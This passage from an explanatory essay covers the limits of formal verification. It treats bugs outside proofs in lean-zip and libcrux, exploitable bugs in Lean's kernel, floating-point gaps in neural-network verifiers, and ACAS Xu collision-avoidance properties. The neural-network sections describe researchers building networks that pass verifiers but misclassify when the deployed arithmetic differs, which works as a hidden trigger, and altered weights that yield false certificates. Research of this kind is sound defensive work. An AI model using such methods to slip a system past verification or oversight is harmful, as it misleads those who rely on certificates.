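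Most of these items lie outside the proof. Testing cannot replace the proof, however, because a computer's behaviour under familiar conditions does not reliably predict its behaviour under others. Paulson compares a computer to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

### A compression program verified in Lean

Kim Morrison, a developer of the programming language and proof checker Lean, built lean-zip between February and April 2026, according to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026). It compresses and decompresses files, and a language model did much of the work. One of its main theorems is:

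for every x shorter than 1,073,741,824 bytes, decompress(compress(x)) = x

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 experiment in which a language model attacked lean-zip's code after the proofs had been removed. In about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the program more than 105 million times. They found no memory errors in the verified code but led to two bugs elsewhere.

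The more serious one was in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting code that every Lean program needs when it runs. To store n bytes, the runtime requests 24 + n bytes of memory. A malicious 156-byte file can list its data size as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. The sum is 2⁶⁴ + 23, which a 64-bit machine wraps to 23, so the runtime reserves 23 bytes and tries to read an enormous amount of data into them. Bentley's binary search failed for a similar reason, but here the error is in the trusted base, so no proof about lean-zip could have revealed it. The error affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time. A fix was awaiting approval when the author updated the article.

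The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads archives. That code tries to reserve as much memory as the size stated in a file, without checking that size, so a tiny file can crash the program. Nobody had proved any theorems about this part.

The theorem above is also not a full specification of a compression program. If compress and decompress both returned their input unchanged, they would satisfy it without compressing anything. It also covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed, not files created by other programs. These limits don't make lean-zip useless, because the project includes other theorems about the compression format.

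### Wrong specifications in a cryptographic library

The company Cryspen maintains libcrux, a partly verified cryptographic library. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code. One of these caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Another was in hpke-rs, where a 32-bit message counter returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages. The software then reused numbers that must never repeat, which can let an attacker read or forge messages.

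The other four were in specifications and proofs. Kobeissi works for Symbolic Software, which sells security services and is in open dispute with Cryspen, but anyone can check the arithmetic in his examples.

One concerns ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key, designed to resist quantum computers. To save space, ML-KEM compresses numbers between 0 and 3,328 to d bits and later converts them back. The standard defines the conversion of y as 3329·y / 2ᵈ, rounded to the nearest whole number. A program can round a quotient by adding half the divisor before dividing and discarding the remainder. So the correct formula adds 2ᵈ⁻¹:

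(3329·y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ

Cryspen's specification added 1,664 instead. That number is right for compression, which divides by 3,329, but the specification also used it for decompression. With d = 4 and y = 1, the specification gives 312 instead of the correct 208. The running code used the right formula.

Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) claims that the specification is wrong on every input for each of five values of d. This is true for d = 1, 4, 5 and 10, but for d = 11 the two formulas agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs, including 0. The post also claims that completed proofs would have shown the code correct against the wrong definition. No sound proof could have done so, because the code and the specification give different results. An attempt to finish the proof would have exposed the mistake.

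The mistake went undetected because the proof checker F* had not checked that proof. The project's settings made F* *admit* the module, which means accept its claims without proof. A second error in the specification went undetected for the same reason. The specification omitted a step that converts numbers back from one representation to another before adding them, although the running code performed the step correctly.

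Symbolic Software also found a false lemma that certain 12-bit numbers always fit in one bit. A 12-bit number can be as large as 4,095, and one bit can hold only 0 or 1. This module was slow to check, so the default settings skipped it. Cryspen's status page nevertheless listed the module as fully verified.

The fourth fault in this group concerned ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures. Symbolic Software (2026) found a false axiom that made the proofs relying on it unsound. The axiom was about AVX2, a set of Intel instructions that process several numbers at once. Symbolic Software also found two places where the running ML-DSA code departed from the standard. Both were among the nine faults in unverified code, and Cryspen fixed them in March 2026.

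Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, had already replied to the first reports in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). He accepted that unverified parts of libcrux had bugs and admitted introducing one of them himself. He wrote that nobody had so far found a bug in the verified code, and that users must still trust the compilers, the system libraries, F* and hax, which translates the code into F*'s language. Symbolic Software later criticised hax as well, in *The Verification Facade* (2026).

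The two sides disagree partly about words. In all three ML-KEM cases the fault was in a specification or a lemma, so Bhargavan's statement could still be true of the code that runs. But code whose proof nobody has checked should not count as verified. Their disagreement about the facts is more serious. Bhargavan wrote that every change to the project requires a fresh check of all the code, while Symbolic Software found no automated process that ever checked the slow modules.

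Cryspen later changed how it reports problems. In the documentation of *libcrux 0.0.4*, it promises security advisories for releases with bug fixes from February 2026 onwards. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw* quotes Bhargavan as telling The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories". In August, VulnCheck's *CVE-2026-76234* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of security flaws, listed several of the faults and the versions that fix them.

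HACL*, an older library that Bhargavan helped to develop and that Firefox and Linux use, consists of about 135,000 lines of code generated from verified sources and 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years its developers twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found errors in the unverified C, which makes up little more than 1% of the total. Kobeissi also compared libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptographic library and found the same types of fault in both. The projects differed in how clearly they documented what they had verified and in whether they regularly ran the proofs.

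### Faults in a proof checker

McCarthy's hope rested on a checker that people examine with great care. Lean has a small *kernel*, the part that makes the final check of each proof. According to the release notes of Lean (2026), in July 2026 Patrick Hulin found, with the help of a language model, a bug that could make the kernel accept a proof of anything, including a contradiction. To exploit it, an attacker would need to run a malicious program in the same process as the kernel. Lean's developers replied that such a program already had simpler ways to get bad proofs accepted, and that their recommended method for checking untrusted proofs was not affected.

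In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described another bug, which affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1. The bug made Lean mark a very short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked. The theorem is true, but its known proofs are extremely long, so the short one cannot be genuine.

People found ways to exploit both bugs. Someone writing a proof in good faith seems unlikely to trigger either one, though nothing rules it out. The danger is greater when the author has a reason to cheat.

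### Which links failed

| Link | Faults |
|---|---|
| Intent to specification | IronFleet's rule on repeated requests; Chapar's assertion that cannot fail; the two ML-KEM specification errors; two errors in HACL*'s specifications |
| Specification to verification model | The three verification tool bugs in Fonseca and colleagues' study; libcrux's false lemma; the two bugs in Lean's proof checking |
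| Verification model to deployed system: a false assumption | The 11 shim-layer bugs in Verdi and Chapar; the false axiom about Intel instructions; the overflow in Lean's runtime |
| Verification model to deployed system: code that no proof covered | lean-zip's archive reader; nine faults in libcrux and hpke-rs; the bugs in CompCert's front end; the bugs in HACL*'s unverified C |

The numbers in the table can't show which link is weakest, because the investigators looked in different places and for different lengths of time. One fault in a specification may also matter more than ten in a shim layer, since every program verified against that specification can have the same flaw.

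Few of these faults are in verified code, but that is to be expected, as it was with seL4's defects. Comparing similar systems gives better evidence of the value of verification. Of the three distributed systems, IronFleet had the fewest unverified components, and it was the only one in which Fonseca and colleagues found no shim-layer bugs.

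## Does a proof about a neural network hold for the network that runs?

Most neural network verifiers prove properties of a function over the real numbers, but the network runs on *floating-point* numbers. These have a fixed number of significant binary digits, so the computer rounds the result of nearly every operation. A proof about the real-number network may therefore fail for the network that runs, just as Bentley's proof about unbounded integers failed for 32-bit ones.

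### What rounding does to a sum

Over the real numbers, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1. A computer also gets 1 in *double precision*, which uses 64 bits per number. It gets 0 in *single precision*, which uses 32 bits and is the usual default in neural network software.

This happens because single precision can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, which is 16,777,216, but not 16,777,217. The computer rounds the sum back to 16,777,216, so the 1 is lost before the subtraction.

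The order of operations also matters. If the computer subtracts first, as in 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1, it gets 1 even in single precision. Floating-point addition is not *associative*, which means (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c).

A neural network's computation consists largely of long sums, because each neuron adds many weighted inputs. The order of the additions depends on the hardware, the software library and how many examples the computer processes together. A graphics processor does many additions at once, and their order may vary from one run to the next. There are 34,459,425 ways to add ten numbers two at a time, even if a + b and b + a count as the same.

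### Two verification problems

Suppose someone wants to prove that a classifier is locally robust at an input c, meaning that it gives every input within a distance ε of c the same label as c. For each of these inputs, the *margin* over another label is the score of c's label minus the score of the other label. Ignoring ties, the classifier is locally robust at c as long as none of these margins is negative.

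Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two versions of this problem. Let f(x) be the list of margins at x in exact arithmetic. The theoretical problem is to prove:

for every x with ‖x − c‖ ≤ ε, f(x) ≥ 0

Now let E be the deployment environment, which includes the number format, the rounding rule, the hardware, the software and every order of operations that they might use. Let r(x; E) be the set of results that the network can produce for x in E. If E always does the same thing, this set has one member. The deployed problem is to prove:

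for every x that E can represent with ‖x − c‖ ≤ ε, and every z in r(x; E), z ≥ 0

A verifier has *theoretical soundness* if the first statement is true whenever the verifier certifies it. It has *practical soundness* if the second statement is true whenever the verifier issues a certificate.

Neither statement implies the other. If f has a negative margin only at an input that E cannot represent, the first statement is false, but the second may still be true. The dangerous case is when the first is true and the second is false, which can happen because r can produce results that f never does. In refinement terms, the model omits some of the deployed system's behaviour.

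### Why a bound on f is not a bound on r

Many verifiers calculate with intervals, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up to allow for their own rounding errors. Suppose such a verifier evaluates the earlier sum as (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1. Both steps are exact, so it obtains the interval from 1 to 1 and correctly proves that f is at least 0.5. But the deployed network outputs 0 if it adds the 1 first.

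The verifier's result is correct for f. Szász and colleagues point out that giving the verifier more numerical precision would not help, because its result would still describe the exact network and not the deployed one.

Following the deployed network's order of operations and precision would help. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 lies between the representable numbers 16,777,216 and 16,777,218, so the verifier uses these as the ends of its interval. Subtracting 2²⁴ leaves the interval from 0 to 2, which contains both the exact answer, 1, and the computed answer, 0.

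Szász and colleagues prove that this works for any sum if the environment always adds the numbers in one known order. If the environment may use any order, they prove that an interval calculated in one order can miss a possible output. For a correct lower bound, a verifier could use the order that gives the smallest output, but that order is hard to find. Adding the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always give it. Szász and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that there is no efficient way to find it in general.

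### Eight verifiers and some deceptive networks

To test verifiers in practice, Szász and colleagues altered a network that recognises handwritten digits. Each altered version classifies images normally in some environments and almost always wrongly in others. The environment's arithmetic, rather than anything in the image, triggers the wrong behaviour.

One version classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. Another version's accuracy depended on the order of additions. With the same software library and the same type of processor, it classified 0.11% of the images correctly when it processed them one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them ten at a time.

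The researchers then ran eight verifiers on the first 100 test images. A practically sound verifier should certify none of these images, because the network misclassifies nearly everything in at least one environment.

| What triggers the wrong behaviour | Verifiers that certified no image | Verifiers that missed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | None | All eight |
| Order, easiest version | All eight | None |
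| Order, harder version | DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN |
| Order, hardest version | None | All eight |

Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes on the harder version to luck, since those verifiers are not guaranteed to cover every order. For example, their intervals may have been wide enough to include the bad output.

Every verifier failed in two rows, the precision test and the hardest network. In the precision test, the trigger was always a precision other than the one the verifier used. The result therefore shows that a verifier must be set to the deployed network's format, but not that it would fail with the right setting. The hardest network never misbehaved in any of the eight environments the researchers tried. They still count the verifiers as having failed on it, because people can rarely list all the orders that a complicated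 environment might use. A team that controls its environment completely could reasonably disagree.

### Earlier attacks on verifiers

Jia and Rinard had found false certificates several years earlier. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), they pointed out that many verifiers model floating-point arithmetic inaccurately and that the verifiers' developers rarely discuss the consequences. They attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier, using networks trained to recognise digits and small photographs. For each of five ways of computing a network's layers, they found pairs of similar images that the network classified differently, although MIPVerify had certified that no such pair existed.

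They darkened an image that MIPVerify had certified until it was only just certifiable, without altering the networks. As the image changes, the smallest margin in its neighbourhood changes continuously from positive to negative, so it passes through every small positive value. A complete verifier must certify the image as long as this margin is positive, however small. But once the margin is smaller than the network's rounding error, the running network may give the wrong label.

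Jia and Rinard also considered an attacker who supplies the network itself. This could happen if a company uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an outsider. When they supplied the network themselves, Jia and Rinard could also mislead CROWN, an incomplete verifier.

In 2021, Zombori and colleagues found a different weakness in verifiers that rely on a separate optimisation program, the *solver*, which also uses floating-point numbers. They built a network that caused numerical errors in the solver, so the verifier could be wrong even about the exact network f, which is a failure of theoretical soundness. When Szász and colleagues repeated the attack, it succeeded against MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly, all of which use optimisation. It failed against DeepPoly, DeepZ, GCP-CROWN and the double-precision version of β-CROWN, and RefineZono's solver stopped with an error.

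### False certificates from a verified certifier

Jia and Rinard's argument about darkened images applies to complete verifiers. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, shows that more conservative verifiers, which leave many robust inputs uncertified, still do not always leave enough room for rounding errors.

Murray studied a cautious method that relies on a *Lipschitz constant*, a number L that limits how fast a margin can change. If two inputs are a distance d apart, their margins differ by at most L·d. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. So if the margin at an input is m, it stays positive for every input within ε as long as

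m > Lε

Tobler and colleagues formally verified their certifier, which calculates with exact fractions and so makes no rounding errors of its own. Murray nevertheless found counterexamples for all three image classifiers on which they had evaluated it. In each, the certifier guarantees that an input keeps its label up to some distance ε, but the network gives a different label to an input within that distance.

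| Precision of the running network | Distances ε at which Murray found counterexamples |
|---|---|
| Half (16 bits) | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |
| Single (32 bits) | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Double (64 bits) | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

These counterexamples do not contradict the certifier's proof, which assumes that the network runs in exact arithmetic. Szász and colleagues had blamed changes in the order of additions rather than rounding errors as such, but Murray's results show that rounding alone can produce counterexamples even when the order stays the same.

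The distances are far smaller than those people usually want to certify, which are 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141 for these three networks. Murray therefore also searched at the usual distances, using real test images and neighbouring images with ordinary pixel values, and found no counterexample for any certified image.

That changed when he altered the networks' weights. The alteration made the digit classifier's rounding errors about a million times larger but barely changed its certificates or its accuracy, which fell from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, and at least 24 of those certificates were false. At least 2.5% of the certificates were false for the altered network that classifies pictures of clothing, and at least 7.9% for the one that classifies small photographs.

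### Adding rounding to the calculation

A larger L would not solve the problem, because L·d shrinks towards zero as two inputs get closer, while rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close they are. Murray solves it by keeping L for the exact network and adding a separate allowance for rounding.

Suppose the running network computes a margin of m = 0.30 at some input, with L = 2 and ε = 0.14. Then Lε is 0.28 and the original check passes. Now suppose that rounding can shift the margin by at most δ at any input in the region. The guarantee then changes as follows:

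| Lowest possible value | δ = 0.005 | δ = 0.015 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact margin at the given input (m − δ) | 0.295 | 0.285 |
| Exact margin anywhere within ε (subtract Lε) | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| Computed margin anywhere within ε (subtract δ again) | 0.010 | −0.010 |

Rounding counts twice because it affects both the margin that someone measures and the margin at the nearby input. The corrected condition is

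m > Lε + 2δ

A margin of 0.30 passes when δ = 0.005, because it only has to exceed 0.29, but fails when δ = 0.015, because it then has to exceed 0.31. In the second case, the exact network still keeps its label, because its margin cannot fall below 0.005. The running network might change its label, but the calculation does not prove that it does.

The real check uses a slightly larger allowance for the nearby inputs than for the given one, since some of them contain larger numbers. To calculate these allowances, Murray follows the rounding error through the network one layer at a time. Each layer can multiply the error it receives, and then adds new rounding error. If every layer could double the error and added one millionth, the error could reach 1, 3 and 7 millionths after the first three layers, and about a thousandth after ten. He also has to check that no number gets too large for the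 format, because the usual limits on rounding errors would not apply if one did.

The corrected check rejects every counterexample that Murray found, and it certifies nothing at the usual distances on the altered networks. For unaltered networks in single precision, the following percentages of test inputs pass. The last column is for a version that also runs the network in double precision to measure some of the rounding error instead of using the worst case for all of it.

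| Task | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for worst-case rounding | Using measurements too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS (particle physics data) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST, 62 types of character | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 types of character | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

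The loss is small except for CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 images contain more numbers, so the allowance for rounding is larger, and the distance to certify is less than half as large. The allowance is therefore large compared with Lε. The network's size does not explain the larger loss, because the EMNIST network for 62 types of character has the same architecture and loses little more than one percentage point.

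Certifying each input takes a few milliseconds on a laptop, but the certifier first needs limits on how far each layer can stretch its input. For the CIFAR-10 network, calculating these limits in exact fractions took tens of hours, while Murray's method takes about 20 seconds. A proof checker has confirmed his theorems, but the roughly 2,000 lines of Python that apply them remain unverified.

### Comparing the remedies

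A straightforward remedy would be to make the environment predictable, so that the verifier can follow the same steps as the network. Szász and colleagues think practically sound verifiers will need strong assumptions of this kind. But *TAO* (2025) notes that forcing a computer to use a fixed order of operations slows it down and takes engineering work. *TAO* instead accepts small differences between machines and lets people who disagree about a result check whether it lies within set tolerances. This checks individual results and does not prove a property of all inputs.

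The main alternatives differ in which errors they cover:

| Remedy | What it covers | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Error bounds | Rounding, often in any order of addition | The bounds may be too loose to certify much |
| Verifying the network's code | The arithmetic and order written in the code | Current tools struggle with more than one layer |
| Fixed-point arithmetic | Differences caused by order, with simple limits on rounding | Numbers can overflow, and the network has to be converted |
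| Proof certificates | Errors inside the verifier | Proofs can be very large, and usually concern the exact network |

The rounding-error bound that Murray uses for a neuron's sum holds in whatever order the computer adds the terms, although his machine-checked proof covers only one order. This is an advance on the verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested. The bound does not cover some things a processor might do, such as merging several operations into one before rounding.

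An error bound can also be correct but too loose to be useful. ERAN, another verifier that accounts for rounding, has a single-precision version that adds an allowance for error to each product in its analysis. This version verified 90.46% of the MNIST test images, but no more than 0.02% in the other four image collections that Murray tried. Murray regards ERAN as sound for floating-point networks. However, DeepPoly, the method behind this version, was one of those that missed Szász and colleagues' hardest network, so users should ask which precisions and orders of calculation a claim of soundness covers.

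**Verifying the network's code.** Instead of analysing f, one can write the network as an ordinary program, usually in C, and give it to a software verifier that models floating-point arithmetic. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give an example of what this can reveal. SoftSign is a function that some networks apply to the output of each neuron:

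SoftSign(x) = x / (|x| + 1)

Over the real numbers, a larger x never gives a smaller result. In single precision, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of about 15.000003 gives about 0.9374999. A proof about the exact function would miss this decrease, but a software verifier can find it.

Larger examples are much harder to verify. Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code whose correct verdicts they already knew. The largest networks had 170,000 parameters, fewer than the smallest network Murray certified. On average, the verifiers gave the correct verdict for 11% of the examples, an incorrect one for 3%, and none for the remaining 86%, so roughly one in five of the verdicts they gave was wrong. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

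Part of the difficulty is that C programs use a standard library for mathematical functions, and different versions of the library round differently. Manino and colleagues supplied explicit code for these functions, but the results hardly improved. Even a successful proof would be useful only for a system that runs this exact C code, as a small controller might, and not for a network that runs through a different library on a graphics processor.

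A *fixed-point* number is a whole number of small units of a fixed size, such as 1/256. Adding such numbers is the same as adding whole numbers, so the order makes no difference unless a sum is too large for the format. Products must still be rounded, but rounding to the nearest 1/256 changes each one by at most 1/512, so a sum of 100 products is off by at most 100/512, or about 0.2. If the computer instead adds the exact products and rounds only the sum, the error is at most 1/512.

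Jia and Rinard recommended networks of this general kind, and Szász and colleagues consider fixed-point arithmetic a promising route to practical soundness. But converting the weights changes the network, so people have to check that the converted version is still accurate and prove the property for that version. They also have to rule out overflow. A 16-bit number in units of 1/256 cannot reach 128, and a sum that passes this limit can wrap around, as the product in the tank alarm did.

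A verifier can write down a proof of its result, called a proof certificate, which a separate, simpler program checks. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that people then need to verify only the checker. Verifying a mature verifier directly would be close to infeasible, according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025). If the verifier finds that the property is false, it needs no certificate, because anyone can check the counterexample by running the network on it.

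This remedy addresses errors like those that Zombori and colleagues exploited inside a solver, provided the checker doesn't make similar ones. But Cordeiro and colleagues observe that the checker built into the verifier Marabou also uses floating-point arithmetic. Researchers have since built a checker that is itself formally verified.

Few verifiers can produce such proofs. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes their size as an obstacle and proposes a way to shorten them. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) instead proves the property for a simplified network. The certificate must also show that the simplified network allows for everything the original can do. As with refinement, the property carries over to the original only if both parts are correct.

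Checking a certificate about f, however carefully, does not establish that r has the same property. A perfect checker would accept a valid proof about exact arithmetic even if the network violates the property in single precision. Certificates therefore complement the other remedies but cannot replace them.

### How much does the gap matter?

For an ordinary network in single precision, the gap seems to matter little. Image files usually store each pixel value as one of 256 levels. On a scale from 0 to 1, neighbouring levels are 1/255 apart, or about 0.004. The largest distance in Murray's single-precision counterexamples is 0.000002, about 2,000 times smaller, so two different images stored this way cannot be that close together.

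His failure to find counterexamples at the usual distances is only moderate evidence, because the search may have missed some. The corrected check gives stronger evidence because it covers every nearby input that the network can receive. On MNIST, it confirmed all but about one in 400 of the certificates that ignored rounding. On CIFAR-10, even the version with measurements left more than a quarter of the certificates unconfirmed, and nobody has shown whether those hold for the running network.

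The gap matters much more if an attacker may have supplied the network. A certifier that ignores rounding cannot distinguish Murray's altered networks from the originals. Ordinary testing wouldn't help much either, since the altered networks are almost as accurate. Testing would expose some of the networks that Szász and colleagues built, because they get nearly everything wrong once triggered. But the testers would have to use the same precision as the deployed system and process the same number of images at a time. Someone who accepts networks from strangers therefore needs a certificate that takes the deployed arithmetic into account.

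The gap also grows as precision falls. Murray's largest counterexample in half precision has a distance of 0.009, about the same as changing five pixel values by one level each. Manino and colleagues note that specialised chips often use 16-bit or even 8-bit formats to save time and memory. Murray's check certified nothing in half precision, and neither did the version of ERAN he adapted for comparison. He suggests modelling chips that multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in single precision, which would reduce the rounding the check has to allow for.

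## Does a property proved of a network make the system safe?

Even if a verifier allows for rounding, so that its proof holds for the network that runs, the proved property may not be the one people wanted. They wanted aircraft to stay apart or cars to stop at stop signs, but they verified something easier to write down.

### An intruder straight ahead

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers worked out the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a very large table. Researchers then trained neural networks to imitate the table using about a thousandth of the space. Albarghouthi's example of the slow, distant intruder concerns these networks. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* describes them as the oldest benchmark in the field.

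Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, list the system's inputs:

| Input | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ρ | Distance to the other aircraft, the "intruder", in feet |
| θ | Direction of the intruder, as an angle from the aircraft's own heading |
| ψ | Heading of the intruder, as an angle from the aircraft's own heading |
| v_own and v_int | Speeds of the aircraft and the intruder, in feet per second |
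| τ | Seconds until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation |
| a_prev | The previous advisory |

One of the five possible advisories, "clear of conflict", means that no action is needed. The other four are weak left and right turns, at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and right turns, at 3 degrees per second. The system has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of τ, so each network receives only the other five inputs. Each network scores all five advisories, and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

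Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, tested ten properties of these networks. One of them covers an intruder that is directly ahead and coming closer:

if 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,
then "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score

The angles are in radians, so a ψ close to π means the aircraft are flying towards each other. Katz and colleagues proved the property for all 42 networks they tested it on, so these networks always advise a turn in these situations.

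In the situations this property covers, the aircraft approach each other at about 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves an aircraft sideways by only about 22 feet in that time. Bak and Tran count it as a near collision when two aircraft at the same altitude are less than 500 feet apart, and at these speeds and angles that will happen whatever the network advises. The property shows that the networks react to an obvious danger, but by then reacting is no use unless the aircraft are at different altitudes.

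When a property failed, someone had to decide whether the network or the property was wrong. Katz and colleagues expected that "clear of conflict" would never be the worst-scoring option when the intruder was slow and far away, but this was false for 35 of 36 networks. The networks were strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, and the team later judged this behaviour acceptable, so the error was in the formula. Another property failed because a network's output differed from the original table, and the team planned to retrain that network.

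### What happens when the aircraft move

Whether two aircraft collide depends on a loop. The network chooses an advisory, the aircraft turns, and a second later the system faces a new situation. If x is the situation at time t, f the choice of advisory and F one second of flight, then

xₜ₊₁ = F(xₜ, f(xₜ))

The system is safe if no sequence that starts outside its operating range reaches a near collision. Researchers call this a *closed-loop* property because each output affects later inputs.

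Bak and Tran set out to prove it under conditions that favour the system. The sensors are perfect, the aircraft obeys every advisory exactly and at once, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. They worked backwards from the collisions:

1. They divided all possible near collisions into 1,267,200 small sets.
2. For each set, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
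3. They kept the earlier situations in which the networks would have given the advisory that leads to the near collision.
4. They repeated this until no situations were left, or until they reached one in which the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range.

If no situations are left, that near collision cannot happen. If the search gets beyond the system's range, it has found a complete route from a safe start to a near collision.

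The third step would require running the networks on infinitely many inputs, so Bak and Tran rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid. The search is therefore exact for a system that rounds its inputs this way, but not for the original system. Whenever they found a route to a near collision, they replayed it with the original networks.

The search usually took less than a minute to find a near collision that also occurred with the original networks. In one case, a fast intruder approaches a slow aircraft. The system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft is too slow to get away. This may be due more to the range being too short than to an error in the networks.

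In another case, which is harder to excuse, the intruder is coming from behind and the slower aircraft is already moving out of its path. The system turns the slower aircraft back into the path, causing a near collision that would not otherwise have happened.

In a third case, the intruder's bearing passes through directly behind the aircraft, where the angle θ jumps from −π to π although the aircraft have hardly moved relative to each other. At that moment, a few seconds before the near collision, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right. Bak and Tran think the jump is a likely cause.

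This is consistent with what Katz and colleagues proved. Each property limits the network's output in one region of inputs, and the regions leave out many situations that aircraft pass through on the way to a collision. Inside a region, a property may allow several advisories, including one that later leads to a collision. The property above, for example, allows a turn in either direction. The properties also contain no facts about how aircraft move. In Jackson's scheme, they belong to the specification S, and the requirement R does not follow from S without the assumptions W about the world.

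Properties of single outputs can be enough if someone derives them from the motion. Suppose there is a set I of situations that includes every starting situation and no near collisions, and suppose that

for every x in I, F(x, f(x)) lies in I

The aircraft then start in I and are still in I after every second, so they never reach a near collision. I is an invariant, like the one in Hoare's proof of his division program. Checking the condition involves only one advisory at a time, but the result covers flights of any length. No such set exists for the original ACAS Xu networks over their full range of speeds, because following their advisories can actually lead to a near collision.

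Bak and Tran obtained a proof for aircraft flying at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, which took about 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases. The proof applies to a version of the system that rounds its inputs. They suggest that designers could build the rounding into the real system so that the proof would cover it too, though this would slightly reduce performance. The analysis also checks for near collisions only once a second, and two aircraft closing at 2,400 feet per second can cross the danger zone in less than half a second. Bak and Tran say that known methods could extend the analysis to the time between checks.

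Simulation was much worse at finding the problems. With the aircraft at the same altitude, 1.5 million random encounters produced about 17 near collisions on average. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07, so most batches of 1.5 million contained none. Engineers had originally judged the system by how much it reduced near collisions in simulations, but a system can do well on that measure and still cause some collisions itself. These networks are an early prototype, so the results do not show that later versions of ACAS Xu are unsafe.

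### When the picture changes and the label stays the same

"Less than 500 feet apart" is at least easy to write as a formula, but nobody has a formula for "a picture of a 3". Researchers instead verify local robustness, which requires the label to stay the same within a distance ε of a given image. Local robustness can stand in for correct labelling only if no image within ε shows something else.

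In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption on a classifier of handwritten digits by Zhang and colleagues. A proof guaranteed that, for 87% of the test images, the classifier gives the correct digit for the original image and for every altered version in which no pixel changes by more than 0.4, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white.

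Tramèr and colleagues looked for images within this distance that people would read as a different digit. For each of 100 test images, a program found the most similar image of another digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and altered the original to resemble it. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled a mix of altered and unaltered images. The researchers counted a digit as changed if at least 70% of the people who saw it gave it the same new label.

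| Altered images, all within 0.4 of the original | Images that people read as a new digit | Images on which the classifier agreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| 100 made by the program | 37% | 63% |
| 50 made by hand | 88% | 12% |

Guessing among ten digits would achieve about 12%. The proof is still correct. The classifier kept its original label for 96% of the images made by the program, much as certified, but keeping the label was wrong once a 3 had become a 5.

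The assumption must fail at some distance. Every pixel value between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of the middle value, so every image is within 0.5 of the same plain grey square. A classifier that was locally robust at every image with ε = 0.5 would have to give every image the same label as the grey square.

A smaller ε does not fully solve the problem. Suppose the nearest image with a different meaning is at distance 0.3 from the original, while a brighter copy of the original at distance 0.35 keeps its meaning. If ε is below 0.3, the certificate doesn't cover the brighter copy, and the classifier may mislabel it. If ε is 0.35, the certificate covers both images, so the nearer one must get the wrong label. No choice of ε includes exactly the right images, because the distance measure doesn't match what people see.

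A better measure would always place images with the same meaning closer together than images with different meanings. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as the classification task itself. Anyone who could state the right property in this form would no longer need the network, because they could classify any new image correctly by comparing it with one labelled example of each digit and choosing the closest.

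Making classifiers more robust also made them worse in this respect. On the program's altered images that people read as a new digit, an ordinary network's label matched people's 51% of the time. Four of the five robust networks matched 8% to 19% of the time, and the fifth 27%.

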